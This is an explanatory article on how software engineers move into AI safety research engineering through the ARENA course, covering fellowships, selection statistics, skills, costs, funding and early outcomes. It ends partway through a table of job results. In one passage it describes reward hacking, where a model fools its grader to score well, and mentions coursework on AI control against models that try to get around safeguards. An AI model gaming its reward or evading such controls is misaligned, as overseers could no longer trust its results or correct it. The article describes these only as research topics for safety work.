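# Moving from software engineering into AI safety research engineering through ARENA

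## What is the ARENA route, and how many software engineers take it?

AI safety research is the study of how to keep advanced AI systems from doing serious harm. Researchers test what models can do, try to work out what goes on inside them, and look for ways to train them to behave as intended. Most of this work is experimental, and experiments on large models take a lot of code. Research engineers write much of this code, and some of them came from ordinary software jobs.

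The Alignment Research Engineer Accelerator (ARENA) is a full-time machine learning course for people who want to do AI safety research engineering. It lasts four to five weeks and takes about 30 people at a time at the London Initiative for Safe AI (LISA), an office shared by several safety organisations and training programmes. The teaching materials are free online. In the call for applicants to its ninth course (5 October to 6 November 2026), ARENA says earlier participants went on to research fellowships such as MATS and LASR Labs, and to engineering jobs at places like Apollo Research and METR, which test AI models for dangerous behaviour. People therefore usually picture the route as studying alone, taking ARENA, doing a fellowship and then getting a job, though many follow a different order.

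### What a research engineer does

In mid-2026, the AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a British government research body, advertised for research engineers and research scientists together. Its *Research Engineer/Research Scientist* advert describes how the roles differ. Scientists propose and design experiments, analyse the results and are responsible for the evidence through to the written report. Engineers build the systems and tools that make the research possible and fast. They scale up experiments, automate tedious tasks and fix the infrastructure.

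One sample project was to reproduce a result about reward hacking, using a model whose weights anyone can download. Reward hacking is when a model that learns by trial and reward finds ways to score well without doing the task. This sometimes happens in training, and it can lead to bad behaviour in settings unrelated to the training (emergent misalignment). The engineer is mostly responsible for building practice tasks with a grader that a model can fool, keeping a long training run going across many processors, saving copies of the model along the way, and running the same behavioural tests on each copy. Deciding which comparison would separate a real effect from an accident of the set-up is mostly the scientist's job.

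Much of this would be familiar to a backend engineer, but the users are a few colleagues who want an answer rather than a product, and their needs may change with the results of last night's run. A bug in a training loop can also make a finding wrong without causing the error or complaint that a bug in a web service usually would. UK AISI still asks its engineers for production-quality Python, along with some familiarity with PyTorch (the Python library most used for neural networks), experience with large language models at scale, and experience of working in a research team or building tools for one. It asks scientists for research proposals, the ability to find flaws in safety claims, and "research taste", meaning judgement about which questions deserve the time. It expects both engineers and scientists to show a track record of good work and to be able to direct AI agents and check what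 they produce.

Engineering and research jobs overlap. UK AISI invites candidates from anywhere between the two and only asks which way they lean. Anthropic says on its careers page, *Shape how AI meets the world*, that its engineers do a lot of research and its researchers do a lot of engineering. It advises people with an engineering background to apply as engineers, because they will do better in the interviews, and adds that about half of its technical staff had no machine learning experience before they joined.

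### The steps, and how people rearrange them

Self-study comes first because ARENA does not take complete beginners. Applicants should already code well in Python and know some linear algebra, calculus and probability. This stage has no admissions test and no fixed length. In ARENA's closing survey for the eighth course, people who had finished it estimated that learning all of its content unsupervised would have taken them 9.6 weeks on average. Many who study alone use ARENA's own materials, and ARENA runs a Slack group for them. In *My Experience Self-Studying The ARENA Program*, Zhang (2026), a software engineer who worked through the course this way, rated it 9 out of 10 for usefulness and enjoyment, but said that studying alone became isolating. Zhang had already encountered machine learning in a computer science master's before GPT-2 came out in 2019.

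Some programmes fall between studying alone and attending the London course. AI Safety Montréal's *AI Safety Technical Fundamentals* is a free programme for people who work or study during the week. It runs on 14 Saturdays from November 2026 to March 2027, and participants use the ARENA materials with an instructor present. Applicants submit a code sample instead of taking a coding test. ARBOx, the two-week bootcamp described in OAISI's *Alignment Research Bootcamp Oxford*, covers a compressed selection of similar content and suits people who are new to mechanistic interpretability, the study of a network's internal workings.

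ARENA participants work in pairs through structured exercises, on topics from neural network basics to safety testing, and finish with a one-week project of their own. The first week is optional. ARENA selects applicants based on how likely they are to go into AI safety rather than general AI development, and on their technical aptitude, especially in Python.

Fellows are supposed to produce new research results, whereas ARENA participants mostly work through existing ones. MATS, the best known of the fellowships linked to ARENA, connects fellows with established safety researchers. According to MATS's *Advance your career in AI alignment & security*, the fellowship lasts 12 weeks, in Berkeley or London, and fellows can apply for a further 6 to 12 months. MATS moved to three cohorts a year in 2026. Its entry requirements vary with the research track and the mentor. According to MATS's *Summer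 2025* programme page, everyone began with a general application, and some then faced interviews, work tests, coding assessments or writing samples.

LASR Labs runs a more uniform programme. The next one lasts 13 weeks in London, from 11 January to 9 April 2027. Participants spend the first week judging possible projects, then form teams of three or four and write a research paper under a supervisor. LASR Labs looks for machine learning engineering experience, strong quantitative skills, a willingness to experiment under uncertainty and clear writing about results. It tests applicants with a skills assessment and an interview. Past participants include engineers with a decade at Google. LASR Labs has no formal requirements, but it expects successful applicants to have some of the following: research experience in a relevant area, experience working with language models, experience in research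 or machine learning in industry, or a relevant doctorate. An engineer who has spent ten years on payment systems may well have only the experience with language models.

Some AI companies run their own fellowships. The Anthropic Fellows Program lasts four months and is open to technical people "regardless of previous experience". Fellows do an empirical project, mostly using open models and public interfaces rather than the company's internal systems. Built In's *This Anthropic Fellowship Offers $3,850 a Week* describes the program as full-time work towards a research output such as a paper.

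The last step is getting a job, and the employer tests candidates again. UK AISI's process can have up to six stages: a CV review, a screening call, a technical assessment, a research interview, a behavioural interview and a final conversation with senior leaders. UK AISI lists training "such as through the MATS program" as a useful extra for research scientists, but not for research engineers. The extras it lists for engineers are open-source contributions, work with very large models and experience of automating work with AI agents. If an engineer already has those, a fellowship isn't obviously the best next move, at least for getting a job there.

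Very senior engineers have a more direct route. In November 2026 Anthropic took applications for a residency of six weeks, three months or six months, aimed at professors, technical founders and staff-level engineers (a grade above senior engineer at many companies). It requires no background in machine learning and gives residents time to learn it. A resident could in effect do the self-study, the course and the fellowship in a single program. Anthropic reasons that, as models improve, research depends more and more on framing an agenda and judging what is worth doing, and that senior people from other fields often do this well already.

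Others get into AI safety first and use ARENA to fill gaps in their skills. Of the 26 people who finished ARENA's eighth course, eight came from AI safety work or fellowships, some of them straight from another training programme, and six had secured a full-time safety job before the course began.

Application deadlines also make the standard order hard to follow. For their January 2027 cohorts, MATS closed applications on 6 September 2026 and LASR Labs on 20 September. ARENA's ninth course began on 5 October, so anyone who hoped to go straight from it into either fellowship had to apply before taking it. Those who waited can apply for the next MATS cohort from 17 December, but it starts on 1 June 2027, nearly seven months after the course ended.

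### How ARENA chooses

Applicants fill in a form, which ARENA expects to take no more than 90 minutes, then take a coding test and have a video interview. ARENA described the test for its seventh course as "Leetcode-style", meaning short algorithm puzzles like those many software companies use in hiring, so working engineers will at least have seen the format. ARENA 8.0, the eighth course, took applications from 24 February to 8 March 2026, ran the coding test from 19 March to 5 April, held interviews from 6 to 10 April and announced decisions on 15 April. The course started on 25 May, which gave people with jobs about six weeks to arrange leave.

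Competition has grown quickly. About 350 people applied to ARENA 4.0 in 2024 and a similar number to ARENA 5.0 the next spring. Applications fell to about 280 for ARENA 6.0, then rose to about 370 for 7.0 and 571 for 8.0.

ARENA gives two figures for how many of those 571 got an offer, 30 in its report's summary and 35 in the account of selection. The larger figure fits the rest of the report better, because ARENA says that eight of the people it selected could not come and that 27 started. One left partway and 26 finished. Depending on the figure used, only one in 16 or one in 19 got an offer.

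### How many software engineers take the course

In the five cohorts from autumn 2024 to summer 2026, ARENA counted 32 experienced software engineers among 143 participants, a little over one in five.

| Cohort | When | Software engineers | Experience counted | Held or were pursuing a doctorate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARENA 4.0 | Sept–Oct 2024 | 10 of 33 (30%) | over four years | 4 |
| ARENA 5.0 | Apr–May 2025 | 5 of 28 (18%) | over one year | 11 |
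| ARENA 6.0 | Sept–Oct 2025 | 6 of 27 (22%) | over one year | 7 |
| ARENA 7.0 | Jan–Feb 2026 | 7 of 29 (24%) | over one year | 7 |
| ARENA 8.0 | May–June 2026 | 4 of 26 (15%) | over one year | 12 |

The first row is not directly comparable with the others, because ARENA set the bar for an experienced engineer at four years in 2024 and at one year afterwards. The later rule would give a count of at least ten for ARENA 4.0, so the fall since then is at least as steep as it looks. The lower bar also means that someone 14 months out of university counts as an experienced engineer in the last four rows, though few people would call that mid-career. The numbers are also small, and the drop from ARENA 7.0 to 8.0 is three people.

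Only one participant in ARENA 8.0 was working as a software engineer when they joined, so at least three of the four with engineering experience were doing something else by then.

ARENA describes the cohorts before 8.0 as "weighted towards mid-career software engineers", but the counts support this only weakly. The description fits 4.0 best, though even there the ten people with more than four years' experience were less than a third of the cohort. In 5.0, people with or working towards doctorates outnumbered engineers by more than two to one. In 6.0, there were seven full-time students and six software engineers. ARENA wrote that "a large proportion" of 7.0 were mid-career engineers, but only seven of the 29 participants had even a year's experience, and the vast majority of the cohort were in their mid-twenties to early thirties. Some of those seven may have been mid-career, since a 32-year-old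 can have worked for ten years, but they made up no more than a quarter of the cohort.

Ages in 6.0 ranged more widely, from 18 to 53. The oldest participant had worked in software development, management consulting and academia, but the cohort also included four undergraduates, compared with one in 5.0. ARENA's description is fair if it means that engineers were usually among the larger groups, but it could mislead readers into thinking that the typical participant was an engineer with a decade in industry.

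ARENA had noticed the move towards academics before 8.0. In its report on 5.0, when engineers became fewer and doctorates more common, it said that this "was not a deliberate choice" and suggested that the cause might be a selection process that favoured people who could show substantial engagement with technical AI safety. According to the same report, ARENA did deliberately choose more experienced participants on average, because it wanted people who could contribute to the field very soon. Eight of the 28 participants were already alignment researchers. ARENA may not have intended to admit fewer engineers, but it did intend to favour people closer to the work, and a doctoral student can usually show that more easily than someone employed to do other work.

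ARENA describes the makeup of its 8.0 cohort more than it explains it. Many participants were doctoral students and postdocs who wanted to leave academia for AI safety, from fields as different as epidemiology and particle physics. Others already worked on safety and wanted stronger machine learning skills. ARENA also deliberately advertises in narrow channels, such as the job board of the careers charity 80,000 Hours, AI safety groups and its own mailing list, so an engineer with no ties to the field may never see the call for applications. ARENA does not break applicants down by occupation in its reports, and it withheld some details of its selection in 2024 to keep its methods private. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether fewer engineers applied in 2026 or fewer got in.

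## Which engineering skills carry over, and what has to be learned?

### What carries over

Research code is often slow, fragile and hard for anyone but its author to run, so an engineer can be useful to a research team before understanding much of the research. BlueDot, which runs AI safety courses, gives examples in a post for software engineers. An engineer might take an experiment that works on 1,000 examples and make it run efficiently on millions, or raise the team's GPU use from 30% to 90% with better batching and memory management. They might also find out why a set of tests partly failed overnight and make the failed ones retry automatically.

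BlueDot thinks engineers can usually do this kind of work if they know the basics of machine learning and ask the researchers good questions. Designing new training methods or leading a research direction takes far more. The post's writer is neither an engineer nor a safety researcher and relied on advisers, so I would trust the post's list of jobs more than its claim about how little they require. UK AISI, for example, expects more of its engineers.

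Jay Bailey worked as a software engineer for three or four years, with little or no machine learning, before moving into AI safety. In *Reflections on my first year of AI safety research*, he describes working in 2023 with Joseph Bloom, an interpretability researcher who now leads UK AISI's Model Transparency team. They studied decision transformers, networks that learn to predict the actions of another AI agent that has already learned a task by trial and reward. They hoped to find something like a goal inside the network.

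At first, Bailey had a lot of trouble getting the code to run, even though Bloom had made a Docker container for it (a package containing a program and the software it needs). He struggled to put in the hours and blamed his productivity. Only later did he realise that he hadn't known how to start. He also put off asking Bloom for context because he assumed a smarter person wouldn't need it.

Eventually they found an arrangement that worked. Bloom noted engineering tasks he wanted done but had put off, and Bailey did them. The analysis in their final write-up is almost entirely Bloom's, but Bailey produced or improved many of the figures.

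Bailey explains the arrangement with the economic idea of comparative advantage. Suppose Bloom does research five times as fast as Bailey and engineering twice as fast. An hour of Bailey's engineering then saves Bloom half an hour, in which Bloom can do research that would take Bailey 2.5 hours. Although Bailey is worse at both jobs, he adds 2.5 times as much research by doing the engineering as he would by doing research himself.

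Bailey made these numbers up as an illustration, and they leave out the time Bloom spends explaining tasks. If explaining each hour of Bailey's work takes Bloom 18 minutes, Bloom gains only 12 minutes, which is worth the same as an hour of Bailey's research, so the advantage disappears. Bailey kept the explaining time down by taking many small tasks. Bailey's work also frees Bloom's time only if Bloom would otherwise have done the tasks himself, though finishing other tasks may still improve the project.

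Before this project, while at MATS, Bailey spent many hours trying to get better at mathematics. He came to see this as a mistake, because he was never going to catch up with people who had pure maths degrees and had competed in the Maths Olympiad, and he could have been building on his engineering skills instead. The linear algebra did help when he took up interpretability, though he had learned it from a more rigorous textbook than he needed. His experience is therefore a much stronger argument against trying to become a mathematician than against learning the maths that a project uses.

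### What ARENA adds

An engineer mainly needs to learn how models work and to practice building and training them. ARENA covers this in four taught weeks, followed by a project week.

In the optional first week, participants learn PyTorch by writing neural networks and the loops that train them. All but two participants in the eighth course took it. The next week covers transformers, the kind of network behind modern language models. Participants build a small one from scratch, then reproduce results from well-known interpretability papers, such as finding circuits, which are groups of components that together produce a particular behaviour. Several people found this week too fast, and some got only about halfway through the material.

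In the reinforcement learning week, participants build agents with two standard algorithms. A deep Q-network (DQN) learns to estimate how much reward each possible action will bring, while proximal policy optimisation (PPO) adjusts the agent's behaviour directly, in small steps. Participants then use PPO to train a language model through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

The evaluations week is closer to ordinary software work. Participants choose a danger to test for, write a pipeline that uses a language model to generate test questions, and run tests with Inspect, UK AISI's evaluation library. They also build an agent, a language model with tools and a program that lets it work through a task in several steps. ARENA has recently added material on AI control, the study of safeguards meant to work even if a model tries to get around them.

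The table gives average self-ratings out of 10 from the 26 people who finished the eighth course, and their estimates of how long each week's content would have taken them alone.

| Taught week | What participants rated | Before | After | Weeks to learn alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fundamentals | Neural networks | 5.7 | 8.0 | 2.6 |
| | PyTorch | 4.3 | 7.0 | |
| Transformers and interpretability | Interpretability overall | 3.7 | 6.3 | 2.4 |
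| | Building a one-layer transformer | 6.6 | 9.2 | |
| | Identifying circuits | 4.3 | 7.9 | |
| Reinforcement learning | Reinforcement learning overall | 3.0 | 6.0 | 3.3 |
| | Building a DQN agent | 3.3 | 7.9 | |
| | Building a PPO agent | 2.9 | 7.6 | |
| | RLHF, given working PPO code | 4.6 | 8.5 | |
| Evaluations | Evaluations overall | 3.7 | 7.3 | 1.3 |
| | Designing an evaluation | 5.0 | 8.1 | |
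| | Building a language model agent | 4.5 | 8.3 | |

The last column adds up to the 9.6 weeks that participants estimated for learning the whole course alone, so that figure excludes the project week and should be compared with the four weeks of teaching. Reinforcement learning would have taken them longest to learn alone. Evaluations would have taken only a little longer than the week they spent, and participants felt they could have learned much of that material independently. An engineer who is used to calling unreliable web services and logging the results could probably do the same.

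These ratings show how confident people felt on the last day of a course they had enjoyed. ARENA publishes no test results and no later survey of how much people remembered. When it asked participants to look back at their first ratings, most thought they had been about right, but a significant minority thought they had rated themselves too low, which makes the gains look larger than they were. Participants also gave themselves 7.6 for building a PPO agent but only 6.0 for reinforcement learning as a whole. They had just built such an agent with teaching assistants on hand, and presumably they could see how much of the field they had left to learn.

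ARENA doesn't break the ratings down by profession. Only four of the 26 had more than a year's experience as software engineers, so the averages mostly describe other people. I would guess that engineers start higher on building agents and lower on the theory of reinforcement learning, but the figures can't confirm this.

Declan McKenna, an iOS engineer, described how he met the material in *deco's quick takes*. He wasn't a complete newcomer, as he had spent the previous year on image classification with TensorFlow, another neural network library. (Claude, Anthropic's AI model, rewrote the post from his rough draft, so the phrasing is often not his own.)

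McKenna first took ARBOx, the two-week Oxford course, after a week of preparation. He was often the weaker partner in pair programming, because others had postgraduate or professional experience of machine learning while he was trying to remember basic PyTorch syntax. His years of Swift, unit tests and design patterns felt irrelevant in a notebook full of operations on tensors, the arrays of numbers that networks compute with. He learned a lot from partners who patiently showed him what he was missing.

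His main gaps were PyTorch, linear algebra and tensor operations. He spent the next four weeks working through ARENA's fundamentals at his own pace, with flashcards, videos and extra reading, rather than aiming for a notebook a day as the London course does. An engineer with similar gaps would probably benefit from starting the optional fundamentals week early and taking it slowly.

Even his programming skills didn't carry over fully. Two of the fellowships he applied for that autumn, including Anthropic's, used a timed coding assessment that was closer to practical work than to algorithm puzzles. He prepared for a week but did much worse than he had expected, because he was fairly new to Python and made mistakes when he worked fast. He also disliked most of the tests that involved writing about research papers. By then he suspected that pure research wasn't for him, and he was more drawn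 to building tools for researchers.

### Does ARENA teach the right things?

In *A Proposal for a Better ARENA*, a MATS research manager who had previously been an ARENA participant and teaching assistant argues that the course trains the wrong skills. The exercises are small and self-contained, with known answers and ready-made tests, so they give little practice at deciding which experiment to run, setting up the infrastructure or judging whether a direction is worth pursuing. Researchers have to do all of this, usually while writing code with an AI model.

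The manager would replace the taught weeks with four one-week research projects: one on interpretability, one on evaluations, one on fine-tuning or reinforcement learning, and one of the participant's choice, possibly an open-source contribution. A preparatory week would cover tools and working habits, such as estimating an experiment's computing needs, coding with language models and running code safely in Docker. Applicants would have to know the existing ARENA material, and fellows from programmes like MATS could mentor participants.

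In the comments, the manager added that ARENA teaches less practical machine learning than people assume. Participants mostly use the training settings they are given, and they don't have time to tune them or learn to recognize when they are causing a problem. The course also spends little time on data cleaning or managing a cluster of machines. I think this matters less for experienced engineers, some of whom already know about data and clusters. They are more likely to lack practice in designing experiments, so the criticism still fully applies to them there.

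A commenter, sturb, who had done ARENA and MATS, largely agreed. Sturb thought most of the really valuable material would fit into a week, mainly the part on how transformers work and some of the interpretability. Solving the exercises had not noticeably made sturb a better researcher. The hard parts of research are asking good questions, designing experiments and developing a feel for the field, whereas ARENA mostly teaches the technical side of writing code, which coding agents increasingly handle. Sturb still thought most people in AI safety would be better off taking ARENA, because of the people they would meet and the confidence they would gain.

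James Hindmarch, ARENA's programme lead, who posts as JamesH, liked the idea of research weeks but didn't want them to replace the taught material. He accepted that four weeks of projects would probably do more for people who already knew that material, but he worried that few of them would apply, since most people struggle to get through it alone. He added that many programmes already offer research, while fewer teach the skills that come before it, and he expected open-ended projects to need more teaching staff. When someone asked about an acquaintance who could easily teach themselves interpretability, he replied that there were probably better ways than ARENA to improve at it.

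James Lester, who has worked on admissions and evaluation for ARBOx, also wanted the projects to follow a taught course. ARBOx participants gave an average of 9.15 out of 10 when asked whether the course helped them develop technical skills, which suggests they learned a fair amount, though Lester acknowledged that these are again self-reports. He agreed that many people get more than 40% of ARENA's value from ARBOx in 40% of the time, but expected someone with five weeks free to learn more from the full ARENA course.

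Much of the disagreement is about who takes ARENA. The research manager believes most participants could already do a decent one-week project. That may well be true of the eight people in the latest cohort who came from AI safety work or fellowships, but it is less likely to be true of an engineer who has never trained a model. Another commenter said that if ARENA's material became an entry requirement, the field would lose talented coders who don't have time to complete it on their own.

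I think Hindmarch and Lester are right that most engineers coming straight from industry should learn the material before doing projects. The manager is also right that the exercises aren't enough. Some participants in the eighth course wanted clearer guidance on what separates a strong evaluation from a weak one, including how to choose baselines and judge statistical significance, and several suggested more time for projects, though ARENA ran a hackathon as well as the final project, giving people two chances to try their own research.

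### What coding agents change

Bailey's arrangement with Bloom would be harder to justify today, because he took small tasks that needed little explanation, and those are the easiest for a researcher to hand to a coding agent.

In Bailey's example, his engineering is valuable because Bloom is only twice as fast at it. If agents speed up both of them equally, the only change is that the list of tasks runs out sooner. If Bloom gains more from agents, perhaps because he knows exactly what he wants from the code, he might become five times as fast as Bailey. An hour of Bailey's engineering would then save Bloom only 12 minutes, and Bailey might as well do research. But an engineer who is better than the researcher at getting reliable work out of agents would narrow the researcher's lead and become more valuable.

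Evidence from the big AI companies suggests that engineers still have plenty to do. In its October 2026 safety report, *Gemini 4 Argon*, Google found no significant end-to-end acceleration of its AI research and development, although AI was taking over some components of the work. Humans remained involved, but their involvement could range from a single sentence of instruction to an afternoon of debugging.

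This finding may soon be out of date. In November, The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026) reported that the lab's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, considered AI's help in building newer AI a major factor in the lab's growing capabilities. According to Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), METR concluded that Anthropic's capabilities were advancing at roughly twice their earlier rate, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI probably accounted for most of the speed-up. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders can't properly check this conclusion.

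Figures from OpenAI are more useful to an engineer choosing what to specialise in. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) examines where coding agents help its researchers and where they remain uneven. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports that agents finished 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without human help. They did well at checking training runs but failed 75% of complex coding tasks involving inference (running a trained model). Making inference fast and dependable is one of the jobs on BlueDot's list, and for now it looks like a safer speciality than monitoring training runs.

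None of these companies measured what a newly hired engineer adds to a safety team, so job adverts are a useful check. UK AISI requires candidates to supervise agents and verify their work, and it lists building systems that coordinate agents among its sample projects. Engineers who have spent years reviewing code and debugging live systems should have a head start on verification, but they still need enough machine learning knowledge to notice when code that runs without errors has produced a meaningless result. ARENA's participants seem to have noticed the demand for these skills, since agentic coding was among the topics they most often asked the course to add.

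## What does the change cost in money and time?

ARENA pays most of its participants' expenses, so the main cost to an engineer is lost salary. The amount depends largely on how long the engineer goes unpaid between and after programmes.

### What each step pays

ARENA paid no stipend for its ninth course, but it covered travel to and from London, visa costs, accommodation and meals. An engineer who already lives in London gains little except the meals, because they still pay their own rent or mortgage.

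The fellowships do pay, and their rates rose in 2026. LASR Labs offered £11,000 for its summer programme and offers £15,000 for the one that starts in January 2027. MATS offered $5,000 a month in autumn 2026 and will pay $6,400 a month from January. Its extension pays $7,680 a month, and more than 80% of the fellows who apply for it get it.

People who can't relocate have at least one paid option. AE Studio's *AIAF Fellowship 2026* describes eight weeks of full-time, fully remote research, though the company is looking for people with a strong machine learning background.

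| Programme | Length | Stipend | Per week | Also covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARENA, October 2026 | 4–5 weeks | None | None | Travel, visa costs, accommodation, meals |
| LASR Labs, January 2027 | 13 weeks | £15,000 | £1,154 | Flights, food, office space |
| MATS, June 2027 | 12 weeks | $19,200 | $1,600 | Travel, housing, food |
| Anthropic Fellows, May and July 2026 | 4 months | Paid weekly | £2,310 or $3,850 | Benefits that vary by country |
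| AIAF Fellowship, 2026 | 8 weeks | $12,000 | $1,500 | Travel to a final event in Los Angeles |

Anthropic pays its fellows in Britain twice as much per week as LASR Labs does. Anthropic's rate is equivalent to about £120,000 a year, so some engineers would earn more as fellows than in their old jobs. However, Anthropic doesn't sponsor visas for fellows, who must already have the right to work in Britain, the US or Canada. LASR Labs and MATS help with visas.

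In mid-2026, UK AISI expected to pay a new research engineer £85,000 to £95,000, or possibly £105,000 to £115,000 for an exceptional candidate. It also contributes 28.97% of base salary to a pension. In the lower pay range, about half the pay is a technical allowance that doesn't count as base salary, so the contribution is about £12,800 a year rather than the £26,000 you would get by applying the percentage to a full £90,000 salary.

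### A worked example

A hypothetical engineer in London earns £78,000 a year, or £1,500 a week, and spends £600 a week on living costs. They leave their job to take ARENA in October 2026, join LASR Labs in January 2027 and then spend four months looking for work. ARENA ends on 6 November and LASR Labs starts on 11 January, so they have nine weeks between the two programmes.

| Stage | Weeks | Forgone pay | Stipend | Living costs | Effect on savings |
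|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARENA | 5 | £7,500 | £0 | £3,000 | −£3,000 |
| Wait for the fellowship | 9 | £13,500 | £0 | £5,400 | −£5,400 |
| LASR Labs | 13 | £19,500 | £15,000 | £7,800 | +£7,200 |
| Job search | 17 | £25,500 | £0 | £10,200 | −£10,200 |
| Total | 44 | £66,000 | £15,000 | £26,400 | −£11,400 |

The engineer gives up £51,000 in salary after subtracting the stipend, and needs £11,400 in savings, £8,400 of it before the fellowship starts. Each extra month of job search uses another £2,600, so starting with only the minimum would be rash. These figures ignore tax. Including it would shrink the loss, because the engineer would have paid tax on the old salary, but any tax on the stipend would increase the savings needed. Free meals would reduce the savings needed a little.

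If the new job pays £90,000, the middle of the range UK AISI expects for most candidates, the engineer earns £12,000 a year more than before and makes up the £51,000 in a little over four years. If it pays £65,000, the bottom of UK AISI's published scale, they lose another £13,000 every year and never make it up.

Keeping the old job changes these totals more than anything else the engineer can control. They could take unpaid leave for ARENA, go back to work for the nine weeks and resign only when the fellowship begins. Or they could go back to work after ARENA, skip the fellowship and apply for research engineering jobs while still employed.

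| | Leaves before ARENA | Returns to work until the fellowship | Returns to work and skips the fellowship |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forgone pay, less stipend | £51,000 | £37,500 | £7,500 |
| Savings needed | £11,400 | £6,000 | £3,000 |
| Years to recover at £90,000 | 4.3 | 3.1 | 0.6 |

Skipping the fellowship is by far the cheapest plan, but the engineer then applies without a research paper or a supervisor's reference, and has to prepare for interviews in the evenings. A better-paid fellowship also greatly reduces the cost of the change. At Anthropic's rate, this engineer would earn about £14,000 more over four months than in the old job.

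### How long it takes in practice

One person who set out from New Zealand to become a safety research engineer, and now teaches for BlueDot, tells newcomers to expect study and job hunting to take about a year. The 44 weeks in the example are close to that, and they don't include preparation for ARENA. Preparation can take a long time for someone with a job. ARENA's participants estimated that learning the course material on their own would take 9.6 weeks. If those were 40-hour weeks, an engineer with ten spare hours a week would need about nine months. Applicants don't have to finish the material before applying, though, and ARENA's preparatory reading and exercises take only about eight hours.

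A senior software developer who started in 2022 planned on six months and hoped to have a research engineering job at an AI lab by the end of that year, but the change took far longer. The developer received support from Open Philanthropy, a large charitable funder, and completed a machine learning safety bootcamp that paid a stipend, but these didn't provide a stable income. War broke out between Russia and Ukraine in February 2022, and the developer emigrated that summer while trying to learn the new field. Two years after starting, the developer had also taken part in ARENA and MATS and was working independently.

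The developer blames some of the delay on their own choices. They underestimated how complicated the change would be and spent too much time reading and taking notes on AI safety theory, although they were better suited to experimental engineering. They now recommend a 60/40 split between theory and practice; their own was closer to 90/10. They also read English too slowly for the amount of material.

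In 2023 the developer spent 453 hours on a single project that began at AI Safety Camp, a part-time research programme. The project lasted 10 to 12 months and produced a paper at a workshop of NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference. The developer now thinks the team should have published what it had when the camp ended, because the extra months didn't improve the results.

The developer's smaller projects went better. The developer spent a few hours on each of two applications to a UK AISI bounty scheme, which accepted both, then built one of the proposed evaluations in about three weeks and won a bounty for it. The developer considers this more significant than taking part in MATS or ARENA, and advises others to choose projects of one or two months that a senior researcher has approved.

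This account can't show how long a settled engineer needs, because war and emigration would have delayed anyone. But six months would be too short for the full route today, even if everything went well. ARENA starts in October 2026 and LASR Labs ends in April 2027, more than six months later, and the job search may come after that.

### Grants and severance pay

An upskilling grant pays an engineer to study before any programme accepts them. Jay Bailey describes his in *Reflections on my 5-month alignment upskilling grant*. He gave the Long-Term Future Fund, a charitable fund, figures for 50%, 75% and 100% of his contractor pay, and said he might not accept 50%. The fund gave him 75%, plus money for tutors and computing. The official guidance was to spend one or two hours on the application, but he agonised for days over how much to ask for.

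Bailey had hoped for 25 hours of concentrated study a week and managed about 20. In five months, he took a first course in linear algebra, reproduced several reinforcement learning algorithms, built a transformer and completed about three-quarters of another bootcamp's curriculum. This took a little over 400 hours, less than the other developer put into one project. MATS then invited him to Berkeley for two months of research.

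He gives much of the credit to advice and a flexible plan. People at the labs where he wanted to work told him which prerequisites he could drop, so he learned maths alongside machine learning instead of finishing it first. He had also left part of the plan open, so he could switch from reinforcement learning to transformers when he saw the field moving that way. He doubts he would have got into MATS otherwise.

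The grant didn't lead directly to a job. Because MATS paid its own stipend, he still owed the fund six to eight weeks of study, and he planned to look for work then. His terms are several years old, so an engineer applying today may not get 75% of their salary.

The main current funding option is Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy). Its *Career Development and Transition Funding* is open to people at any career stage. Applications have no deadline, and Coefficient Giving aims to review them within six weeks, or sooner for some people who need a quick answer. In May 2026, it began assessing applications jointly with BlueDot, which runs its own related grants, for several weeks. An engineer who waits for an ARENA offer before applying might not hear about funding until the course is about to begin, so it makes sense to apply earlier.

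Severance pay can replace a grant, and it doesn't require a study plan. Three months' pay would give the engineer in the example £19,500 before tax, well above the £11,400 they need. But few people can choose when they are made redundant, and the next ARENA course may be months away when it happens.

### Taking leave

Taking leave only works if the employer agrees to it in time. Several participants in the 2024 course told ARENA that they'd had too little notice to easily take five weeks off work. ARENA had announced the course two months ahead and finished its interviews less than four weeks before the start, and it believed it had lost talented people as a result. It gave both the next cohort and the summer 2026 cohort about six weeks' notice.

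Longer notice hasn't fully solved the problem. Five of the 33 people ARENA selected in spring 2025 couldn't attend. ARENA attributes the loss of eight people before the summer 2026 course to "a mixture of personal circumstances", which may or may not include employers who said no.

Some engineers may not need unpaid leave. ARENA lets people skip the first week if they can't otherwise attend and clearly know the material. The remaining four weeks are 20 working days, so someone with 25 days of paid holiday could take the course without losing pay, though they would have little time off for the rest of the year.

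A fellowship is harder to fit around a job. MATS sends offers for its January cohort in early to mid-November, about ten weeks before the start. An engineer whose contract requires three months' notice would have to resign before hearing back, or persuade their employer to let them leave early.

### Studying part-time

The Technical Alignment Research Accelerator (TARA) is for people who can't leave their jobs or families for weeks at a time. It teaches ARENA's material in person on 14 Saturdays, from 9:30 to 5:00. Participants also study on their own during the week, and in the first round, in Sydney and Melbourne in 2025, this averaged just under three and a half hours a week, excluding the project phase.

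Participants paid a bond of 150 Australian dollars and got 165 back if they attended at least ten sessions and completed a project. Nineteen of the 21 finished. On average, they put their chances of completing the curriculum alone at 42%, so the fixed Saturdays seem to have been a large part of the value. Within about four months, three had found part-time AI safety work through their projects and one had accepted a place on a research programme.

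TARA lets engineers keep their salary but covers less than ARENA. The organisers calculated that the whole ARENA course would take 25 weeks at TARA's pace, so they left out reinforcement learning, though several participants asked for it. Participants also missed the daily contact with working researchers that ARENA's participants get at LISA, and the organisers admitted they hadn't done enough to connect people with fellowships and jobs afterwards.

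TARA is also limited by location. For its second round of 2026, it considered only cities in the Asia-Pacific region, from Auckland to Delhi. An engineer elsewhere could gather a few colleagues and work through the free materials on Saturdays. TARA's organisers offer advice and resources to anyone who wants to copy the programme. Its first round cost about 900 Australian dollars per person, with free venues and volunteers doing much of the organising.

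## How has the route turned out?

ARENA surveys participants on the last day of each course, so its job figures include people who had a job or an offer by then but not anyone who found one later.

### Jobs on the last day

| Cohort | Participants | Confirmed full-time safety roles | In a hiring process | Applying or planning to apply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARENA 4.0 | 33 | 4 | Not given | 24 |
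| ARENA 5.0 | 28 | 8 | Not given | 19 |
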